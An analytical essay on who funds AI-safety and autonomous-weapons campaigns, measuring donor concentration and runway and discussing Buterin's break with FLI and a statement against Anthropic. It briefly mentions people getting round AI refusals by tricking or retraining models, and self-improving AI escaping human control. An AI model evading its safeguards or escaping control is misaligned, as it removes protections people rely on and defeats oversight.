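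FLI accounted for $365,000 of the $376,000 in 2023, more than twice the combined value of the two grants to The Future Society that Kindora lists. If FLI paid in full, its known support for the Global Call's organisers before the launch rises from $520,000 to $885,000. Someone who looked up The Future Society among FLI's grant recipients on Kindora would have missed the largest grant.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI got most of its SFF money well before anyone planned the Global Call, and the table lists no grant for it after 2023. About $1.3 million of the SFF money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with the centre. Open Philanthropy, which helped to launch the centre in 2016, has given it considerably more than SFF has.

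In 2021 SFF recommended $898,000 of Tallinn's money for Andrew Critch's work at the centre. Critch had established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to invent the S-Process. He previously worked full-time at the centre and still has a part-time post there. This was a conflict of interest, whether or not it influenced the decision. The grant has little bearing on red lines, since it came four years before the Global Call and funded one academic's work.

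### PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI

PauseAI, which has groups in more than fifteen countries, says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, from 2023 to mid-2026. Volunteers did most of the work, and the current chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worked full-time without pay for two years.

Around June 2026, PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, which would keep its executive team and pay for two training conferences. About $1 million a year would let it grow as planned and hire a fundraising director, so that losing one grant could no longer force it to close. It also described what it could do with $3.5 million.

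SFF's 2026 recommendations included $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI's global organisation, with no matching condition, plus $38,000 from Tallinn for its German branch. The money for the global organisation is about two and a half times what PauseAI says it spent in its entire history. It also makes PauseAI far more dependent on a few sources than before. If its other income stays at the old average of roughly $200,000 a year and it spends the grants within a year, Tallinn and Moskovitz will fund nearly nine-tenths of its central budget.

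Volunteers reduce this dependence somewhat. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, so it could presumably continue if the global office closed. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders, and SFF's table lists no grant to it, so critics who cite the $1.5 million as money for "PauseAI" in America are confusing the two organisations.

SFF would release at least $1.39 million of its 2025 recommendation for MIRI only as MIRI raised money from others. SFF says that one purpose of such matching pledges is to make recipients more independent. The pledges do push an organisation to find new donors, but those donors give knowing that Tallinn will add to each gift, so their money is not quite independent of his.

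The 2026 list has no grant for MIRI's own work. It names MIRI as the charity receiving $851,000 for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, two research projects whose money MIRI handles. That money is not funding for a ban, so adding up every grant beside MIRI's name in the column of receiving charities would overstate such funding.

Of these groups, ControlAI has the best connections to legislators, and its funding is the hardest to trace. It does not appear in SFF's table in any year, and FLI gave little money directly to Europe in 2024. ControlAI's money could come from private donors, a regranting organisation, or a Longview client whose name never becomes public. Until its donors are known, there is no basis for saying whether effective altruists fund it.

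### Does EA money "underwrite" the campaigns?

Until 2026, nobody guaranteed funding for PauseAI or CeSIA, although critics often say that EA money underwrites the movement to ban advanced AI. PauseAI came within months of closing, and CeSIA's appeal for a sum that EA-linked funders could easily have covered had raised nothing by Christmas. By contrast, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving and SFF among its principal supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about fifty times what PauseAI says it had spent since 2023.

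The weaker claim that some of the campaigns depend on EA-linked donors is largely right. It has been true of PauseAI since the autumn of 2026 and is probably true of CeSIA, most of whose named funders are EA-linked. The Future Society has had regular support from EA-linked donors, though SFF's grants alone do not show what share of its income this is. The claim fits FLI poorly, because FLI depends on Buterin's gift, and there is no evidence either way for ControlAI.

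SFF grants make up most of PauseAI's budget but only 2.4% of SFF's 2026 round, which supported more than a hundred projects. CeSIA and The Future Society together account for another 1%. SFF recommended about as much for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as for PauseAI, CeSIA and The Future Society combined. "EA money" is a loose description of SFF's funding. In 2026 SFF recommended $12,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage, and it has supported work on longevity and on self-governing cities.

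Of these funders, SFF has backed prohibition campaigns most openly, while Longview has recommended the organiser of a more moderate campaign. Coefficient Giving's public call for AI governance work mentions research and training. The $480,000 for PauseAI is in Moskovitz's own name. It shows that Coefficient Giving's main donor was willing to let his money go to a campaign for a ban, at least through a process that relied heavily on other people's judgements, but not that Coefficient Giving itself has begun to fund such campaigns.

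SFF publishes grant amounts but not its evaluators' reasons, so arguments about whether such campaigns deserve funding have to be found elsewhere. When PauseAI asked people who work on AI safety for support, it listed the doubts it hears from them. Some think that public opinion has little effect on decisions about limiting AI, or that nobody could build a strong enough movement in time. Others think a pause is unattainable. Some also fear that a mass movement would do more harm than good by drifting from its original aims, polarising the debate or turning against AI in general.

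PauseAI replied that politicians who already accept the argument will not act until voters ask them to. It said that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, had told it this at a conference in Brussels. It also argued that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy, not only a pause. To prevent drift, PauseAI licenses its name to national groups on condition that they keep to common positions, and it can withdraw the licence.

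The reply about politicians is plausible, but PauseAI has not yet shown that it can mobilise voters. PauseAI says the largest AI safety protest so far, which it helped organise in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The worry about drift is harder to answer with a licence, because a successful movement will attract people who never signed anything. A cautious funder could share all of PauseAI's fears about AI and still prefer to pay for research, because a failed research project wastes money but rarely damages anyone else's cause.

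A donor who backs several intermediaries to spread risk may find that they are not very independent of one another. Tallinn's money has gone through SFF to CeSIA and The Future Society, and also to Longview, in general support grants worth $1.37 million between 2022 and 2024. Longview then recommended CeSIA. FLI, which has Tallinn on its board, has also funded Longview and The Future Society. SFF and Longview make separate decisions about funding CeSIA, but if Tallinn lost interest in red lines, CeSIA's support from both could be affected.

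## The campaign against autonomous weapons and its government funders

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, works closely with governments but has received little of its funding from them. Most of its money has come from anonymous private donors in Geneva.

### Donors and sums

For its first five years the campaign barely had a budget. It had no staff of its own until 2018, and its coordinator worked for Human Rights Watch, one of its founders. Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists two early gifts of $25,000, one from the Network for Social Change in the 2015 financial year and one from the Oak Foundation in 2017. Austria became the first government to fund the campaign in September 2018, when its foreign ministry gave €6,500. At about the same time, several anonymous individuals began giving through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation,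 which helped the campaign raise its whole 2019 budget of $1.2 million.

The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation is an umbrella foundation. It takes money from people who want to give without setting up their own foundation, vets the recipients and monitors how they spend the grants. As with a donor-advised fund, outsiders see only the foundation's name.

The accounts in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) separate the kinds of income, shown here in US dollars.

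| | Year to March 2020 | Year to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1,375,608 | 1,133,336 |
| Governments | 7,100 | 0 |
| Other grants and contributions | 0 | 25,379 |
| Donations | 0 | 690 |
| Interest | 0 | 5,524 |
| Total | 1,382,708 | 1,164,929 |

Foundations supplied more than 97% of the income in both years. The $7,100 from governments is close to the dollar value of €6,500, so it may be the Austrian gift, recorded a year late. The campaign attributed most of its second-year funding to "an anonymous, Geneva-based group of private donors". In later reports, it names only the foundation that passes on the money.

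A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, paid for some outreach and advocacy in the years to March 2024 and March 2025, but the campaign does not give the amount. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now lists its donors as the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, the Canton of Geneva and the City of Geneva, also without amounts. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, most of that year's funding still came through the foundation, so the canton and the city together must have given less than half.

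No church is on the list. The closest to a religious funder is Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation in the coalition. It helped support a Caribbean governmental conference on autonomous weapons in 2023 and helped send ten young campaigners to Vienna in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded work on autonomous weapons, though apparently not the Stop Killer Robots coalition itself. FLI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* records a recommended grant of $136,918 to Heather Roff at the University of Denver, who studied what human control over such weapons should mean. Article 36, a British organisation that co-founded the coalition and coordinated it from 2021 to January 2024, was to take the results to diplomats. Neither FLI's *2023 Grants* nor its selection of its 2025 grants includes the coalition. However, because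 the Geneva donors are anonymous, outsiders cannot rule out that one of them made a fortune in technology.

### Who holds and spends the money

Until August 2025, the coalition did not hold its own money. As its fiscal sponsor, Mines Action Canada, a member organisation, received the grants in its own name and took legal responsibility for them, while the campaign's treasurer oversaw the spending. Human Rights Watch was the fiscal sponsor for charitable gifts. Both organisations sit on the steering committee that governs the campaign.

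Stop Killer Robots is now a Swiss association with its own accounts. The campaign incorporated the association in 2023, but it had no money or staff throughout 2024. It began operating in August 2025 and took in CHF 1,199,228 by the end of December, of which it classed CHF 720,939 as donations and CHF 477,813 as grants. It spent about CHF 481,000 and ended the year with a surplus of CHF 734,763, enough for more than seven months at the same rate. The accounts do not explain the surplus, some of which may be money from Canada or funding meant for 2026. RSM, the firm that keeps the association's books, also prepared the financial statement. The campaign does not mention a separate audit of the statement, whereas outside auditors examined its Canadian accounts every year.

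The steering committee has twelve member organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and the Dutch peace group PAX. It has the final say on strategy, finance and staff. Neither the Swiss foundation nor the Geneva authorities have a seat, so the campaign's main funders have no vote on what it demands. Soka Gakkai International does have a seat, as a member.

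The committee also oversees a programme of small grants to coalition members. In the year to March 2021 the programme distributed $425,100, or 38% of the campaign's spending. One recipient was the Swedish section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which had a seat on the committee at the time. An arrangement like this needs a rule on when members must recuse themselves from grant decisions, but the campaign provides the committee's terms of reference only on request.

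Stop Killer Robots credited these grants with driving its growth from 68 organisations in January 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018. The grants were probably too small, however, for the anonymous donors to have bought the campaign its broad membership. In the year to March 2021, the 82 grants averaged about $5,200 and went to 55 recipients, when the coalition had 174 members. A grant of that size can pay for a seminar or a policy paper, but an established organisation would hardly change its views for it.

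### What Austria and Geneva get for their money

Austria favoured the campaign's proposed treaty before it funded the campaign, so the gift cannot explain its position. It joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument in August 2018, then gave the campaign €6,500 in September. That was about 0.6% of the campaign's budget for the next year, too little to give Austria any leverage over it.

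Austria's gift to the campaign was small, but it can still be embarrassing because the two work together so closely. In 2023 the campaign approached 171 governments to win votes for a UN resolution that Austria led, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). In April 2024 it lobbied "in partnership with Austria" to get states to attend a conference in Vienna, and held its own forum alongside. An opponent of the treaty could accuse Austria of having paid a civil society group to repeat its own policy.

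The timing counts against this, because the campaign names no government among its funders for the four years to March 2025, a period that includes the Vienna conference. The partnership evidently did not need Austrian money to continue, and a shared aim explains it better. The campaign also wanted more than Austria was prepared to accept as a starting point. In March 2025 it complained that the draft text in the UN talks left out a prohibition on systems that target people. In September, Austria and Switzerland were among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate from a revised draft.

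The campaign has published only a brief defence of taking government money. In its 2018 report, it pointed out that governments that led the landmine and cluster munition treaty processes had also funded civil society for "public education, treaty monitoring and related work". This shows that such funding is common in disarmament, but it can still compromise the groups that accept it. A campaign that depends on a friendly government might keep quiet about that government's own weapons programmes, or accept a weak draft because that government wrote it. A government could also exert the same pressure without paying, by deciding who speaks at a conference it hosts.

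Stop Killer Robots has also supported meetings of governments. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2024) describes its support for a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, where 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations. The campaign later supported similar meetings in Trinidad and Tobago and in Sierra Leone. The campaign does not say how much of this support was money and how much was staff time. If it paid part of the costs, anonymous private donors helped to finance meetings at which governments agreed on the campaign's main demand. That would give a diplomat who opposes the treaty a better argument than the €6,500 from Vienna does.

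The canton and city of Geneva are a different kind of government donor because the federal government runs Swiss foreign policy. Their interest is largely economic, so they have more reason to care where a treaty is negotiated than what it contains. The UN and the other international organisations and NGOs in the canton employ more than 36,000 people and bring in CHF 4 billion a year, according to the regional news site Nos Alpes.

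This could matter because the campaign has long complained that a single state can block agreement in the Geneva talks, and it has also promoted the issue at the General Assembly in New York. If much of its budget came from Geneva, the campaign might hesitate to call for the talks to move elsewhere. There is no evidence that it has hesitated so far. It paid for 19 campaigners to attend consultations in New York in May 2025, although the Geneva funding may have started after that.

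### The effect of aid cuts

When the United States cut its funding for the UN and international organisations in 2025, projects in Geneva stopped. In February, the cantonal parliament approved temporary support for the sector. Landmine clearance, a related field, also lost money. Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report April 2023* lists a small grant for a survey of Colombian communities where mine action had been suspended.

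Stop Killer Robots seems to have escaped the direct effects of the cuts, mainly because it had hardly any government aid to lose. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote in the 2025 report that military spending was rising at the expense of humanitarian work and civil society, but she did not mention a lost grant. The cuts may even have brought the campaign a donor, if the canton's contribution was part of its support for the sector, but the campaign does not say whether it was.

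The indirect effects are harder to trace. Coalition members have their own budgets, and any that lost government grants would have less staff time for the campaign. Organisations that lost public funding may also have turned to the private foundations that Stop Killer Robots relies on.

The campaign had begun to give its members less well before 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) and the reports for the other years give these figures:

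| Year to March | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grants (US dollars) | 425,100 | 417,000 | 309,200 | 224,900 | 232,280 |
| Member organisations | 174 | 183 | 232 | 253 | 274 |

The grants fell by 45% over the period while the membership grew by 57%, so the average per member fell from about $2,440 to $850. Almost all of the decline came before April 2024, too early for the American cuts to have caused it. The campaign may have had less income, or it may have chosen to spend more on its own staff, who numbered eight by early 2022.

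The campaign would suffer far more if its private donors withdrew than if any government cut its aid budget. It put only $109,578 into reserve in the two years to March 2021, about five weeks' spending, though its surplus at the end of 2025 was much larger. Short funding commitments also make it hard to hire. Stop Killer Robots once planned to hire someone to work with the technology sector only if it raised enough multi-year funding. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists finding more donors and securing multi-year funding as its priority for 2025. It has since started a newsletter through which readers can donate, but small gifts would have to grow enormously to make a difference, since the campaign received $690 in donations in the year to March 2021.

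### Taking public money and refusing it

FLI refuses all government money, which protects it against the suspicion that it speaks for a state. That suspicion would be especially damaging in Washington, where FLI lobbies legislators and the president opposes global control of AI. The policy does not address the suspicion that a rich patron is behind the organisation, which FLI has to answer by pointing to the terms of Buterin's gift.

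Stop Killer Robots is more vulnerable to questions about private patrons, because it cannot answer them without naming its donors. Public grants could help, since a city or canton gives under its own name and its politicians have to justify the spending to voters. Accepting such money also harms the campaign less than it would harm FLI, because the diplomats the campaign works with are used to governments funding disarmament groups. But Geneva's support can reassure sceptics only if they know how large it is.

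If Stop Killer Robots adopted FLI's rule, it would lose the grants from Geneva and still depend on donors whose names it does not publish. A grant from Austria would barely reduce FLI's dependence on Buterin's gift, and opponents in Washington could then say that a foreign government was paying FLI.

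## What it means for a campaign to be independent of its funders

No donor can take back the money that pays for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The anonymous donors behind Stop Killer Robots could end most of its income, but they have no vote on its demands. Both organisations can fairly call themselves independent, but in different senses, so showing that a campaign lacks one kind of independence does not show that it lacks another.

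### Structure, appearance and private stakes

An organisation is structurally independent to the degree that no funder can direct, punish or close it. A funder can direct it through a board seat, a veto, or a contract that fixes the work in advance. A funder can punish it by withholding or refusing to renew a grant, and can close it if the money would run out before the organisation could replace the grant. The same person can have different powers over different organisations. Jaan Tallinn has one of the five votes on FLI's board, but FLI does not need his money. He has no known role in running PauseAI, but it would be in serious trouble if his grant stopped.

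Perceived independence is the degree to which an audience believes that an organisation's positions are its own, so it varies with the audience. A disarmament diplomat may see no problem with a foreign ministry grant that a US congressional aide would consider disqualifying.

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private stake could bias how they carry out a duty, whether or not it does. Unlike structural dependence, it applies to a person. Showing that the person has both the stake and the duty is enough to establish a conflict, so pointing one out does not accuse them of misconduct, and behaving well does not remove it.

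Any of these can occur without the others. FLI is structurally independent of Vitalik Buterin, who has no power over it and dislikes much of what it does, but it does not always look independent. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (Malwa, 2026) traced FLI's wealth to his gift, and a hurried reader would conclude that FLI is a billionaire's instrument. The $1 billion in the headline is also roughly double what FLI received, since about half of the money went to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India.

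Stop Killer Robots is in nearly the opposite position. Its donors could shut it down by moving their money elsewhere, but the governments that have worked with it for years seem to accept that its demands are its own.

A conflict of interest need not involve a funder. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. He reportedly took the post for a token dollar and no shares. Even so, an adviser to one AI company has a conflict when he publicly judges its rivals, whoever pays for his nonprofit. Conversely, a campaign can depend on a funder without having a conflict of interest. If all its money came from a donor whose fortune is in farmland, she could shut it down, but neither she nor its staff would gain or lose anything from the rules it proposes.

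Conflicts of interest also arise in organisations whose structure protects their independence. Jaan Tallinn, a director and past donor of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was an early investor in Anthropic, and FLI campaigns for limits that would bind Anthropic. FLI says that he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors and that "no other donor past or present" influences its positions, which implies that Tallinn does influence them, as a director with a vote.

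### Counting donors

Donor concentration, the extent to which an organisation's income depends on a few sources, can be put into a number. Take each donor's share of the income, square it and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For an organisation that gets 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its income from three donors, this gives:

H = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

Economists use the same formula to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. Squaring gives extra weight to large shares, so the biggest donor here accounts for nine-tenths of H.

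If *n* donors all gave the same amount, H would be 1/*n*. So 1/H is the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration, called the number of "effective donors". In the example it is 1/0.54, or about 1.9, so the organisation with three donors is about as exposed as one with two equal donors.

The table applies the formula to two real organisations and some invented ones. For PauseAI, it assumes that the global office spends its 2026 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) within a year and raises another $200,000 in gifts too small to affect H.

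| | Income shares (per cent) | H | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70, 20, 10 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| FLI, 2025 | 99, remainder tiny | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| PauseAI, counting Tallinn and Moskovitz separately | 60, 28, small gifts | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| PauseAI, counting SFF as one source | 88, small gifts | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Ten equal donors | 10 each | 0.10 | 10 |
| A thousand equal members | 0.1 each | 0.001 | 1,000 |

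PauseAI appears twice because it is unclear what counts as a single donor. Dustin Moskovitz could keep giving if Tallinn stopped, which is a reason to count them separately. But both men's money came through the same SFF round, so PauseAI could lose both grants at once if the SFF evaluators stopped supporting it.

If ten foundations each give a tenth of a campaign's budget but all of them are passing on one man's fortune, he can cut off the whole income by himself, and the true value of H is 1. An analyst therefore has to trace the money back to its origin before calculating H, and regranting and donor-advised funds often make that impossible. For example, foundations supplied 97 per cent of Stop Killer Robots' income in the year to March 2021. The campaign's accounts are compatible with one person having been behind all of that money, which would mean about 1.1 effective donors, or with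 five people having contributed equally, which would mean 5.3.

Donors can also be linked without anyone controlling them. Suppose that ten engineers at the same AI company each give a campaign a tenth of its budget by selling shares. They decide separately, and none of them can dictate terms, but a crash in the share price would hit all ten gifts at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described this problem on a large scale, estimating the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and reporting that it depended on the stock-market listings of two companies. It would make sense to calculate H twice, once by who decides on each gift and once by what each fortune consists of, because a campaign might score well on control and badly on exposure to the market.

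The formula can also exaggerate dependence. FLI's score is almost the worst possible, but its one big donor is its own sister organisation, the Lightcone Foundation. Relying on that money does not leave FLI open to outside control in the way that relying on a single unrelated donor would.

### How long an organisation could last

An organisation's runway is how long it could continue if all its income stopped, calculated by dividing its reserves by its yearly spending. FLI's runway is six weeks counting only its own reserves and nearly three years if Lightcone's assets are included, so the first step is to establish which reserves are available to FLI.

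How long a campaign can last without new funding also depends on how much it spends. The $1.5 million that SFF recommended for PauseAI's global office would last eighteen months if PauseAI spent $1 million a year, as it would like to, or five years at the $300,000 a year it says it needs to survive. Organisations with low fixed costs can wait out an angry donor, as PauseAI showed during its two years with an unpaid chief executive. Each salary it now adds shortens the time it could hold out against a donor's demands.

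Usually one donor leaves and the others stay. The time an organisation then has is its reserves divided by the gap between its spending and its remaining income:

T = reserves / (spending − remaining income)

Suppose the organisation with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent spends its whole income of $400,000 a year and has $200,000 in reserve. Its ordinary runway is six months. If the largest donor leaves, the organisation still receives $120,000 a year, so its reserves must cover a gap of $280,000 a year and last about eight and a half months. If the smallest donor leaves, the gap is $40,000 a year and the reserves last five years. Finding a large new donor can easily take a year, so the largest donor could close the organisation by leaving, while the smallest could cause it only minor trouble. H and runway are most useful together, because a rich organisation with one donor is less exposed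 than H alone suggests, and a poor one with fifty donors is less exposed than runway alone suggests.

### Influence without orders

Both measures show whether a funder could influence a campaign, not whether it has. Few donors would dictate a campaign's slogans, but they can shape it in at least three other ways. They can choose groups that already agree with them. They can threaten to withdraw their money, either openly or by showing displeasure. They can also have influence without doing anything, if groups keep quiet because they expect a funder to object.

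Funders can influence a debate by selecting which groups to support, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five small groups want a ban on superintelligence and five want better testing, and a donor who sincerely prefers testing funds the second five. Two years later, a legislator meets five professional organisations with offices and reports, all in favour of testing, and a few volunteers who want a ban. They all tell her what they really think, but she hears more from the testing side because of the donor's choice.

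In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog tried to correct perceived misconceptions about what the organization's catastrophic risks team funded and why. Most of the team's money for AI policy had gone into developing talent and basic knowledge, not advocacy for specific interventions, because it was so unclear which dangers mattered most and what would reduce them. That is a respectable reason, but it still meant that a group demanding a particular prohibition had little chance of a grant, without anyone at the funder having to ask the group to soften its demand. PauseAI's long shortage of money and MIRI's dependence on a few sympathetic SFF evaluators are what one would expect if funders influenced these campaigns mainly by choosing which ones to fund.

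Threats are easier to document, though even a documented threat can leave the cause of what followed in dispute. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with Barry Lynn, a critic of monopolies who ran its Open Markets programme. Google had given New America more than $21 million, according to The Week's *Google-funded New America Foundation cuts Google critic*. Shortly before the split, Lynn had published a piece praising the European Union for fining Google. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company and himself a major funder, had responded by emailing New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, to say he was unhappy about it, according to Stanford CIS.

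In emails obtained by The Intercept (2017), Lynn told his superiors that he had lost his job because of pressure from Google. Slaughter and Schmidt both denied it, and another New America executive called Lynn's departure a mutual decision. The public record does not show who was right. But a short note of displeasure from someone connected with $21 million in donations was enough to make an innocent explanation hard to believe. New America's perceived independence suffered whether or not its structural independence had failed.

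An earlier exchange in the same dispute is a better example of anticipation. In June 2016 Lynn's programme was organising a conference on monopolies, with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Slaughter wrote to Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and told him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". The email suggests that Google did not need to threaten anyone. Slaughter was worried about money that New America hoped to receive, and about colleagues who had nothing to do with Lynn's work. An organisation's accounts list its past grants, so they may be a poor guide to whom it is afraid of offending.

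When people stay silent because they expect a funder to object, they leave no record unless, as here, somebody puts the reason in writing and somebody else releases it. Interviews can also uncover this silence. *No such thing as a free donation?* drew on interviews with grant managers and current and former employees at think tanks that work on nuclear weapons policy. Responsible Statecraft (2023) reported that the study found outright censorship, self-censorship and "perspective filtering", which is close to what selection means here. Outright censorship was rare, but one former employee described a research project that the think tank had cancelled at a major funder's request. Former employees may have grievances, and interviews cannot establish how common the silence is. But nuclear policy, like AI policy, is a small field with few funders and many private friendships, so direct orders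 from funders are probably rare in AI policy too.

### Buterin's break with FLI

Buterin was by far FLI's largest donor and was unhappy with it, but he had no further funding to withhold. His case is therefore an unusually good test of how much a donor's threat to stop giving matters.

On 13 March 2026, Vitalik Buterin wrote on X that his 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not mean he agreed with what it was now doing. FLI had won him over with a plan to address all the major risks to human survival, including biological, nuclear and AI risks, to work for peace, and to help people find out what is true. It had since made cultural and political action its main method. Malwa noted that Buterin had raised his concerns with FLI on "several occasions" before going public.

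Buterin's general worry was that large, well-funded political campaigns tend to backfire, and may solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* reproduces his main example, FLI's approach to engineered diseases. FLI wanted AI models and DNA-synthesis machines to refuse dangerous requests. Buterin thought people would get round such refusals by tricking or retraining a model. Those who had relied entirely on refusals might then want to ban open-source AI, since its users can remove the safeguards. After that, they might want to help one "good-guy AI company" dominate the world, which would make the rest of the world their enemy.

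Vitalik Buterin argued that governments that restrict a dangerous technology almost always exempt their own national security agencies, which may be the source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. He would rather fund defensive technology, and had recently put about $40 million towards secure hardware and related systems, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

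Buterin's strongest point is about exemptions. Governments would have to enforce an international ban on superintelligence, and a great power seems unlikely to submit its own military laboratories to the same inspections as a start-up. His argument that safeguards can lead to a single dominant company is less convincing as a criticism of FLI, because its Statement on Superintelligence would stop well-meaning companies along with all the others. Buterin also saw a "very good philosophical path forward" in the Pro-Human AI Declaration and welcomed FLI's research on preventing concentrations of power, so the two sides were closer than the headlines implied.

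According to Buterin, FLI said it changed its method because AI was progressing quickly and it needed to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. This is a reasonable defense of the change, since no one planning in 2021 could have anticipated how much the companies would soon be spending in Washington and Brussels. But it does not address the objection that political victories may put power in the wrong hands.

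FLI heard Buterin's complaints in private and carried on, which matters most for the question of influence. In 2025 it tripled its spending on marketing and communications. If Buterin had been giving the same money in yearly instalments, then each time he complained, FLI's directors would have had to weigh his dislike of political campaigning against the risk of losing most of their budget. But his gift was unconditional, so he could not reclaim it or complain that FLI had broken its terms. He could only criticise FLI publicly and give his future money to others.

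He also chose a recipient he agreed with, FLI, but he chose only once, and over five years that agreement faded. A donor who renews a grant every year makes the choice again each time, which keeps the recipient close to his own views without his making any demands. There is also no sign that FLI held back in the hope of a second gift.

FLI's directors might have defied Buterin even if he had been funding it year by year. People do sometimes give up money for their convictions, and one case cannot separate the effect of the endowment from that of the directors' character. The break is still better evidence of FLI's independence from Buterin than any statement on its website, because it hurt FLI. A donor's public disapproval is embarrassing, and opponents can quote it. The break is not evidence that FLI is independent of Tallinn, or of the other directors who oversee the money.

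### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic had long counted people who work on AI safety among its closest allies, but some prominent figures turned against it as it prepared to go public (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warns that such AI could escape human control, and of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could succeed commercially.

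The signatories included both opponents and advocates of AI regulation. Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Max Tegmark of FLI had signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The list had more than 1,000 names within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

Hendrycks said that some other groups privately supported the statement but feared for their relationships or their funding. He named none of them. If he was right, this is a clear case of anticipation, in which groups that agreed with the statement stayed silent because of what a funder might do, even though nobody had forbidden them to sign.

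There are reasons to be careful with the remark. Hendrycks led the effort, and an organiser whose allies declined to sign has an interest in believing that they were afraid rather than that they disagreed. He named no group, so none can confirm or deny it. He also mentioned relationships and funding together, though they are different pressures. A research group that needs early access to Anthropic's models, or whose staff have friends there, could lose that access or those friendships without losing any grants. Some groups may also have accepted the criticism but thought quiet persuasion would achieve more.

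The list of signatories is a partial test of independence. It includes the heads of ControlAI, CeSIA, PauseAI and PauseAI US, the president of MIRI, the executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and three senior people from FLI. Several of them had a financial reason to hesitate. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, signed even though its new grants came from Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic. FLI's leaders signed although Tallinn sits on their board.

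CAIS has depended on similar donors. A critical forum post, *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, reported that it had received $13 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. That money did not prevent this statement, whatever other influence it had. If Hendrycks still advises xAI, which competes with Anthropic, a sceptic would do better to ask about that role.

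So the best-known prohibition campaigns do not fit the theory that donors with shares in Anthropic silence the campaigns they fund. But these groups were the least likely to keep quiet. PauseAI exists to stop companies like Anthropic, and its volunteers would have been baffled if it had refused to say so. Hendrycks was more likely thinking of groups that test models, train researchers or advise governments. A quarrel with Anthropic would harm these groups, and their silence would go unnoticed. Nobody can tell from a list of people who spoke up how many others kept quiet.

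An anonymous survey could do better by asking the leaders of AI safety organisations whether they agreed with the statement, whether they had signed it, and how much of their present and expected income came from people with a stake in Anthropic. If fear of losing funding mattered, the share of leaders who agreed but did not sign should rise with that income. If it rose instead with how closely they worked with the company, relationships would be the better explanation. Expected income matters because some of the donors whom a group might be afraid to offend in November 2026 had not given anything yet and were waiting for a stock-market listing to sell their shares.

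### Whom an independent campaign answers to

When a campaign no longer depends on its donors, control passes to whoever remains, which in an endowed organisation is the board.

Buterin complained about FLI because he gave it money for one plan and its directors adopted another. Nobody outside the organisation could do anything about it. People who think FLI's political campaigns are the best hope of preventing a catastrophe will be glad that he had no say, while those who share his fears will think the endowment protected a mistake. The legal structure is the same whichever view is right. A supporter who praises FLI's freedom from donors should be prepared to accept the same freedom in a foundation that uses an unconditional gift from a software billionaire to fight every rule on AI.

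FLI's five directors decide what it demands on behalf of humanity, and some of them also oversee the savings at Lightcone. Members of the public cannot vote them out. A regulator can step in if directors misuse charitable funds, but not because their strategy is bad or most people disagree with it.

FLI's directors still need the goodwill of others. If FLI said something foolish, the unions and religious groups that endorsed its declaration could withdraw their names, and legislators could stop returning its calls. That risk restrains FLI, but it affects its reputation more than its budget, and an organisation with a large advertising budget can outlast a bad reputation for quite some time. The need for money may eventually restrain FLI more, because if its savings run low it will need new donors, who will be able to set conditions that Buterin never could.

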